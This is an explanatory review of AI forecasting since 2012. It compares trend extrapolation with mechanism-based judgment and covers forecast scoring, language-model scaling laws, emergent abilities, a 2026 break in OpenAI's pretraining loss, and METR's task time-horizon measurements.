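# Trend Extrapolation and Mechanism-Informed Judgment in AI Forecasting: The Record Since 2012

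## Two ways to forecast AI and how a forecast is scored

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. The modern record starts in 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs compete to name the objects in photographs. Forecasters soon disagreed about how far neural networks would advance. Some measured how fast the systems were improving and extrapolated the trend. Others reasoned from how the systems worked to what they would soon do or could never do.

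A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training sets the weights. An algorithm shows the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this many times. "Deep" learning means that the network has many layers. The Toronto team's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), described a network with 60 million weights that learned from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In a later review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credited the network with almost halving the error rate for object recognition.

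A language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting what comes next, and its loss is its average error at that task. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score AI systems. It is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. For leading models, it has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND.

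The disagreement reached the press within weeks of the contest. Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group, saying that the approach "scales beautifully" and that one need only make it bigger and faster. Microsoft's Richard Rashid said the company's speech recognition software had gone from getting one word in four or five wrong to one in seven or eight, and he expected more training data to bring further gains. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *The New Yorker* with *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). He objected that the networks had no way to represent causal relationships, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to perform logical inferences. He also thought they would probably struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling".

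### Sorting a forecast

Trend extrapolation means fitting a line or curve to past measurements and extending it. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how many hours they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which the best AI agents succeed half the time. As Sarma and colleagues report, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR put one leading model at nearly five hours in December 2025. Going from five hours to a forty-hour week takes three doublings, or 21 months. The trend therefore puts week-long tasks at around September 2027, without using any information about how the agents work internally.

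Mechanism-informed judgment starts from a claim about how a system works or what drives its progress. Marcus's reply to the deep-learning enthusiasts, for example, was that if a network cannot represent causes, tasks that depend on causal understanding will stay out of reach, regardless of the error rate on photographs.

A hybrid forecast extrapolates the inputs to a causal model, or adjusts a trend for known causes. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. Cotra then extended trends in computing to estimate when that much would become available. The median estimate was around 2050. The forecast is a hybrid because it relies on a claim about mechanism, which links brain-sized computation to human-level ability, and uses trends to set the date.

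Forecasts can be sorted by what evidence would change them. Someone who extrapolates METR's trend line should revise the date if a few new measurements fall off the line, but has no reason to revise it because of an argument about causal reasoning. Marcus's forecast depended on whether networks could represent causes, so another one-point drop in the ImageNet error rate would not have changed it. A hybrid forecast can change for either reason. According to Sarma and colleagues, analysts who put newer trend data into models like Cotra's got central dates around 2030 instead of 2040, without any new theory of the brain.

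The test is better at classifying forecasts than forecasters. Most people who extrapolate a trend have some partly stated reason to think it will continue, and most people who argue from mechanism have looked at the trend. Hinton was probably doing both in 2012, since he had watched the results improve and had spent decades working on why they should. But a series of bigger networks that performed no better would have refuted his claim, so it is closer to extrapolation.

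Mechanism arguments can support forecasts of fast progress as easily as slow. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng suggested in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or in the near future. He based that rule on an idea about which tasks suit neural networks, not on an extrapolated trend. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts, includes much older predictions by the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1962 Good argued that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby's intelligence would take only more money, and getting to a young Newton's would take only a little more. People could then teach the machine how it was built and have it design a better one, at which point science would advance explosively. Good's guess for all this was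 1978. By 1970 he had moved his guess for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Extrapolation can also lead to pessimism when progress seems to be slowing. In December 2017 François Chollet, a Google engineer, judged that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" on vision and speech, the problems it had transformed. Marcus's *Deep Learning* opens with this remark and argues that the method might be approaching a wall. In this case, a reading of the trend and an argument from mechanism both supported pessimism.

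### The same dispute outside AI

Parole boards, doctors, admissions officers and intelligence analysts face a similar choice between trusting a rule fitted to past data and trusting the judgment of someone who understands the case. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1954. He called prediction "clinical" when an expert weighed the facts mentally and "statistical" when a formula combined them. About 20 studies had compared the two, and after correction of an error in one study, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later counted 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were more accurate in 8, even though the clinicians had more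 information than the formula used in most of the studies.

Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, studied the question in politics and economics, gathering some 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly worse than a crude algorithm that always predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many kinds of evidence sometimes beat the algorithm by a little. Those who applied one big idea everywhere did worse than random guessing, and formal statistical models beat everyone. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that it is very hard for anyone to do better than simple extrapolation on questions five years out. The economist Bryan Caplan, cited in Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, has objected that Tetlock's choice of questions was unfairly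 hard on the experts.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI. Meehl's formulas weighed the features of a case rather than extending a trend, and researchers could fit them to many similar cases with known outcomes. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, point out that psychiatrists can draw on objective measures from thousands of patients, while an analyst of the Syrian civil war can observe it only once. Deep learning has also happened only once, though it has produced a far longer record of measurements than a war does. Tetlock's warning about people with one big idea does not obviously favour trend lines either, since a forecaster can be just as attached to a single curve as to a single theory. Mellers and colleagues also describe cases in which combining human judgment with statistics did best. In forecasts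 of clinical trials, a model that included people's estimates beat the statistical model alone.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers and considered why, given Tetlock's result, anyone should expect AI experts to foresee anything. They answered that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that longer-term progress in research and development has been "impressively regular" in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy. They noted that AI performance at games, computer vision and certain logic problems had shown similar regularity, which experts could use to make forecasts. They also expected averaging many people's forecasts to help. This is a modest defence of expertise, because much of it relies on experts also being able to extrapolate trends.

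### Scoring

Neither Hinton nor Marcus attached a probability or a date to his 2012 remarks, so no one can score them. Scoring requires a question with a checkable answer and a numerical forecast. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, which *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) defines as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI system will win a contest by the end of the year, another gives 25%, and the system wins. Their scores are (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.25 − 1)² ≈ 0.56.

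| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Both forecasters thought the win unlikely, and a cruder measure that asked only who was on the right side of 50% would mark them equally wrong. The Brier score gives credit for having been less wrong. (Some contests add up the squared error for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different sources need checking before anyone compares them.)

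Under this rule, forecasters also get the best average score by reporting what they believe. If an event has probability q, a forecast of p has an average score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of that expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the average is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. A single outcome, however, is weak evidence of who forecasts better. In the example, the 25% forecaster scores about 0.25 better than the 10% forecaster if the event happens and about 0.05 worse if it does not. Over many such questions, the 25% forecaster therefore comes out ahead only if more than 17.5% of the events occur, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

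Many questions about AI ask for a quantity or a date. A careful forecaster answers with a probability distribution, which is scored by finding the percentile at which the outcome falls. Suppose the best system now gets 50% on a benchmark, and a forecaster expects 60% in a year, with an even chance that the score will land between 52% and 68%. The actual score is 80%. If the forecast was bell-shaped, that result is at about the 95th percentile, so the forecaster gave a score that high roughly a one in twenty chance. One such miss might be bad luck. Over many questions, about half the outcomes should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and if they cluster at one end, the forecaster keeps erring in the same direction. For dates, faster progress than expected produces a low percentile rather than a high one, because the event arrives early.

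A forecast's score means more when compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline is the no-change forecast, which predicts that a quantity will stay where it is. In the benchmark example, it would have predicted 50% and missed by 30 points. The forecaster missed by 20, which is poor on its own but better than assuming no change. If the benchmark score had risen from 25% to 50% over the previous year, extending that trend would have given 75% and missed by only 5 points. The no-change forecast is hard to beat in politics, where most things stay the same from one year to the next, but easy to beat for AI measures that climb every year, so forecasts based on judgment have to beat the extrapolated trend as well.

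A fair comparison of two forecasting methods requires the same question, date, information and scoring rule. Comparisons most often go wrong on the question. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different things. Even small changes in wording matter. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines outdoing people at every task, the even-odds date was 45 years away, but when they asked about automating every occupation, it was 122 years away. Both methods also have to answer the same set of questions. Grove and Meehl describe a 1928 parole study in which three prison psychiatrists left a sizable fraction of cases undecided, while a simple tally of factors gave a prediction for every case. Grove and Meehl excluded studies from their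 own count if one side could skip the hard cases. A pundit who makes forecasts only when confident has the same advantage over a curve that gives a number for every year.

A forecast's date matters because events further ahead are harder to predict. In Tetlock's later tournaments, the best forecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead, so a comparison between an old forecast and a recent one may measure only the difference in how far ahead they were made. A curve fitted after the outcome is known is not a forecast. Meehl's ground rules, as Mellers and colleagues set them out, required formulas to be tested on data that had not been used to fit them.

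Equal information is the hardest condition to meet. Grove and Meehl accepted studies in which the clinician had more information than the formula, because this bias favors the clinician and so can't explain a loss. Arguments about AI usually have the same imbalance, since anyone who reasons from mechanism can also look up the trend, while extrapolation uses only the trend's past values. A win for extrapolation is therefore strong evidence in its favor, but a win for judgment is harder to interpret because it may come from better reasoning or just from the extra information.

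## Extrapolating from computing power: scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its training compute. Forecasters use it to estimate how good a model will be before anyone trains it. Unlike METR's trend line, the equation contains no dates, so forecasting a date also requires estimating when a company will use a given amount of compute.

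A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it after the first three words, and the loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. A loss of 2 means a typical probability of e⁻² for the right token, or about one in seven. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so loss is also called "log-perplexity".

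### Fitting the curve

The forecaster trains a series of small models of different sizes, measures each one's loss on text held back from training, and plots loss against compute on logarithmic axes. If the points fall on a straight line, they follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Extending the line predicts the loss of a larger model that has not yet been trained. A second fitted curve then converts that loss into a benchmark score.

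Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted three such laws:

- L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary), D is the number of tokens in the training text, and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day. Each equation holds only when the other two quantities are not the bottleneck. The large constants depend on the text and the vocabulary. The exponents determine how fast loss falls, and they are so small that ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89.

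Taken literally, these equations let loss fall to zero, which can't be right, because nobody can predict every next word. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted an equation with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the added loss from having too little text. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND.

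Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and wants to know how well a model would perform with 70 times as many parameters and 70 times as many tokens. Training the larger model would take 4,900 times the compute.

| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty (A/N^α) | 0.35 | 0.08 |
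| Data penalty (B/D^β) | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 2.58 | 1.94 |

The larger model is Chinchilla, which DeepMind built to test the equation. Its predecessor, Gopher, used nearly as much compute but had four times as many parameters and trained on about a fifth of the text. The equation gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. As the equation predicted, Chinchilla had a lower loss, and it also did better on most benchmarks. The result overturned the advice laboratories had drawn from the 2020 laws, to spend most new compute on bigger models and little on more text. Both teams had found smooth curves, and Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their laws partly to a training setting that the earlier team had not adjusted to the length of each run. A scaling law describes a particular way of training, so a better way can have a different law.

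The constants are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed DeepMind's data from a graph and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. For the 70-billion-parameter model, their version predicts 1.97, which is 0.04 higher than DeepMind's equation does. If compute grows another hundredfold, split evenly between parameters and text, the gap widens to 0.07, more than half the improvement DeepMind's equation predicts for that step.

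### GPT-4's loss

The best-known advance prediction is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI researchers fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant c is the loss floor, a sets the scale, and b is a negative exponent. The researchers made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started and used none of its partial results. They measured loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was almost exactly on the curve.

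The forecast of GPT-4's loss meets the main conditions for a fair test because it came before the outcome and named a number. But OpenAI published it together with the result, on a graph that omitted GPT-4's actual compute, and might not have published a forecast that missed. No one recorded a judgment-based forecast to compare it with, either. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive signal but complain that the field has few resolved forecasts. The GPT-4 forecast is one of those few. It shows that extrapolation over a factor of 10,000 can work when the forecaster controls the training method and knows how much compute the run will use, but outsiders usually know neither the method nor the compute.

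### From loss to a task score

People usually want to know whether a model can write a working program or pass an exam, rather than what its loss is, and predicting these abilities requires the second curve.

Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, tested such forecasts by hiding the results of larger models and predicting them from smaller ones. The test used eleven model families and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Across a tenfold increase in compute, the typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench's hard subset and 18 points for single tasks. Averages are easier to predict partly because an unexpected jump on one task offsets a delay on another. An 18-point error can be the difference between a system that fails most of the time and one that people would use. At the recent growth rate of training compute for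 leading models, a tenfold increase takes roughly 15 to 20 months, so these are fairly short-range forecasts.

Researchers disagreed about those jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² calculations, and then improved sharply. If many abilities appear this way, forecasters cannot tell from near-zero scores when improvement will begin.

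Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
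|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady rise in the left column produces a long flat stretch and then a steep climb in the right one. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities catalogued on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model ranked the right option first. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

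OpenAI had used much the same idea for GPT-4. To forecast its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. (In the ten-token example, the logarithm of p¹⁰ is 10 log p, which changes smoothly with p.) The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed a trend on Hindsight Neglect, a reasoning test on which larger models had been getting worse. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted a further decline.

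The scoring rule does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on several exam and mathematics benchmarks stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother measures such as the Brier score. Defenders of emergence also point out that a nearly right answer is no help to a user who asks for a sum. For a forecaster, the question is whether some smooth quantity underlies the jump and can be measured in small models beforehand. The arithmetic cases suggest that this is often possible, but Du and colleagues' thresholds suggest that for some tasks it is not, or at least that nobody had yet found the right quantity.

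A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a 30% chance will pick it if the three wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if they get 40%, 20% and 10%. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced much of the unpredictability of scores to this dependence. Forecasting a score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of particular wrong answers, and a general loss figure contains no information about those.

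One response is to replace general loss with a measure closer to the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted each next token in experts' worked solutions to hard problems. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the steps before it. From these predictions they computed 80 statistics, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on rare tokens or on tokens the model was unsure about.

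Patel and colleagues tried this on 18 reasoning models and six benchmarks covering competition mathematics, programming, science and professional knowledge. They chose the combination of statistics using four benchmarks and tested it on the other two. Its ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.81 with their actual ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text and 0.54 for the best single statistic, so most of the gain came from combining statistics. The comparison somewhat disadvantages loss, because the models came from different families and had gone through further training that changes how they predict ordinary text. Ranking existing models is also easier than predicting how a future model will perform. In the result closest to a forecast, Patel and colleagues followed models during training and extrapolated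 benchmark accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. They also cite a 2025 study by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of scaling laws for task scores extrapolate reliably.

### The break in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that people should track progress in prediction, because most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times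 as fast.

The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The measurements may also be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break. The blog also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

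If compute grows by the same factor g every year, the standard law predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly. The part of the loss above the floor is R = aC^−b, where b is now a positive number. R shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly drop in points gets smaller. At any moment, loss falls at a rate of b × R × ln g. To make it fall seven times faster through compute alone, with b and R unchanged, ln g has to be seven times larger, so the yearly growth factor has to rise from g to g^7.

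How strange that is depends on the earlier growth rate. If the compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to start growing about 16,000-fold a year, which no company could pay for. If it had been growing only 50% a year, it would have had to start growing about 17-fold a year, a large jump that a company with a lot of unused capacity could manage for a while. OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to settle this, and Raschka asked for the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis.

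Indirect evidence suggests slow growth before the break. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then solved the problem around March 2026. By then, on this account, it had two years of unused research to apply and more computing power than its earlier models had needed. gw did not claim to know this, only that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used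 different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

On this account, both compute and the training method changed. The law takes compute as an input but not the training method, because its constants hold only for the method used to train the small models. Forecasters often account for better methods by using "effective compute", the amount of computing the old method would have needed for the same result, but then they have to forecast research progress as well as spending. A greater share of code in the training text could also lower loss on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that losses on code, web pages and other text moved closely together across 19 models with public weights. This makes a greater share of code a less likely explanation for the whole break, though OpenAI's models may differ.

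The sudden fall in loss did not produce a matching jump in task scores. Techkoll reports that the capability indexes from METR and the research group Epoch AI, which each combine results from many tests, show no break in early 2026. In the years before, scores had risen without a matching fall in loss. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training but does not depend on the second.

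Ivanov quantified this for the public models by fitting their scores on Epoch's index to their loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best public models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement did not depend on better prediction of text. METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem. Progress in that skill could raise scores even if loss did not fall, and slower progress could keep a fall in loss from raising scores.

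Extrapolating OpenAI's 2022–2025 losses by date would have produced a badly wrong forecast for 2026. That does not refute the scaling law, because the compute figures needed to test it were not published. The most likely explanation is that the inputs and the training method changed together. OpenAI could have forecast the loss of its larger models from small ones trained with the new method, just as it had forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models. Outsiders would first have had to predict that the company would fix its training problems, and when.

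## Extrapolating over time: benchmark scores and task length

An outsider can plot the results of released models against their release dates and extend the line without knowing how a company will train its next model or how much compute it will use. The date serves as a proxy for every cause of progress, from bigger training runs to better methods. This makes the forecast easy to produce, but the outsider can't tell from the line when one of those causes is about to change.

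### Scores near the floor and the ceiling

Benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, but a straight line extended far enough does both. The newsletter Understanding AI gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI systems. The best model scored 13.4% when the test came out, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. If the score kept rising by 31.3 points over each period of that length, it would pass 100% within two more periods.

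To keep predicted scores between 0% and 100%, forecasters usually convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, and the log-odds fall without limit as scores approach 0% and rise without limit as they approach 100%. Forecasters then fit a line to the log-odds of the record-setting models, extend it to a future date and convert the result x back into a score with p = 1/(1 + e^−x). In percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that stays within the range.

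| Humanity's Last Exam | Equal steps in points | Equal steps in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| One period before release | −18% | 3% |
| At release | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| One period later | 76% | 81% |
| Two periods later | 107% | 96% |

Log-odds also change how a forecaster should read small gains on a hard test. Going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 in log-odds, nearly as large as going from 10% to 20% (0.81) and much larger than going from 10% to 12% (0.20). In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of recent forecasts including the writer's own, Todd (2026) argues that some forecasts were too slow because they treated a gain like 2% to 4% as if it were a gain like 10% to 12%.

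Very low scores are also the least reliable. On a test with 100 problems, going from 2% to 4% takes only two more correct answers, which could be luck. The floor and ceiling may need adjusting too, since guessing earns 25% on a four-option test and mistakes in the answer key can make a perfect score unattainable.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Even with log-odds, a saturated benchmark is of little use. METR's measure of difficulty, the time a task takes a person, has no built-in ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish self-contained tasks as quickly as possible. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six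 times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8, so each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by a little over 40%.

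The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of solving each task of that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

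METR first published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity on a finite date. METR also considered a curve that levels off, but growth had shown no sign of slowing, and small changes in the early data would have led to very different ceilings.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of those times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is equivalent to nearly five months of progress if horizons double every four months. ErnestScribbler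 could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which would distort the slope as well.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks of 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025, so some of the growth between them may be due to the small rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. That cannot explain the fast growth since then, which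 all took place above 30 minutes.

### Which years to fit

In January 2026 METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depended heavily on which years the fit included.

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, new 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

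(The first row of the new series reuses the old measurements for models before 2023.) The choice of tasks mattered too. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new set, while that of one version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter, which made the trend line steeper.

Suppose a forecaster in March 2025 projected a one-hour horizon 21 months ahead, to December 2026. Doubling every seven months gives three doublings, or 8 hours. Doubling every four months, which METR's original paper had raised as a possible pace from 2024 onward, gives 5.25 doublings, or about 38 hours. The next table compares both projections with METR's measurements. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

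| Date | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1.0 hour (0.5–1.8), Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0), GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 4.0 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12), Claude Opus 4.5 |
| February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 6.7 hours | about 12 hours (5.3–66), Claude Opus 4.6 |
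| December 2026 | 8 hours | 38 hours | no reliable measurement |

The first four measurements come from the new tasks, though METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, after publishing the first three. After the starting point, the seven-month line falls below every interval. The four-month line falls inside every interval but is always below METR's central estimate. On the seven-month line, a 12-hour horizon would have arrived around April 2027, 14 months later than it did.

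A trend fitted to a shorter period shows a change of pace sooner than one fitted to a longer period, but it uses fewer models, so chance variation among individual models affects it more. On METR's original tasks, the fit since 2024 used so few record-setting models that one unusually good release could have moved it noticeably.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

METR's tasks come mostly from software work. To follow progress more broadly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their equation resembles METR's:

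score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. The function σ converts log-odds into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The study puts GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, they would score about 17% and 93%.

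Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, because the scores of models tested on both show how much harder one benchmark is than the other. Ho and colleagues fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both using WinoGrande, an older benchmark.

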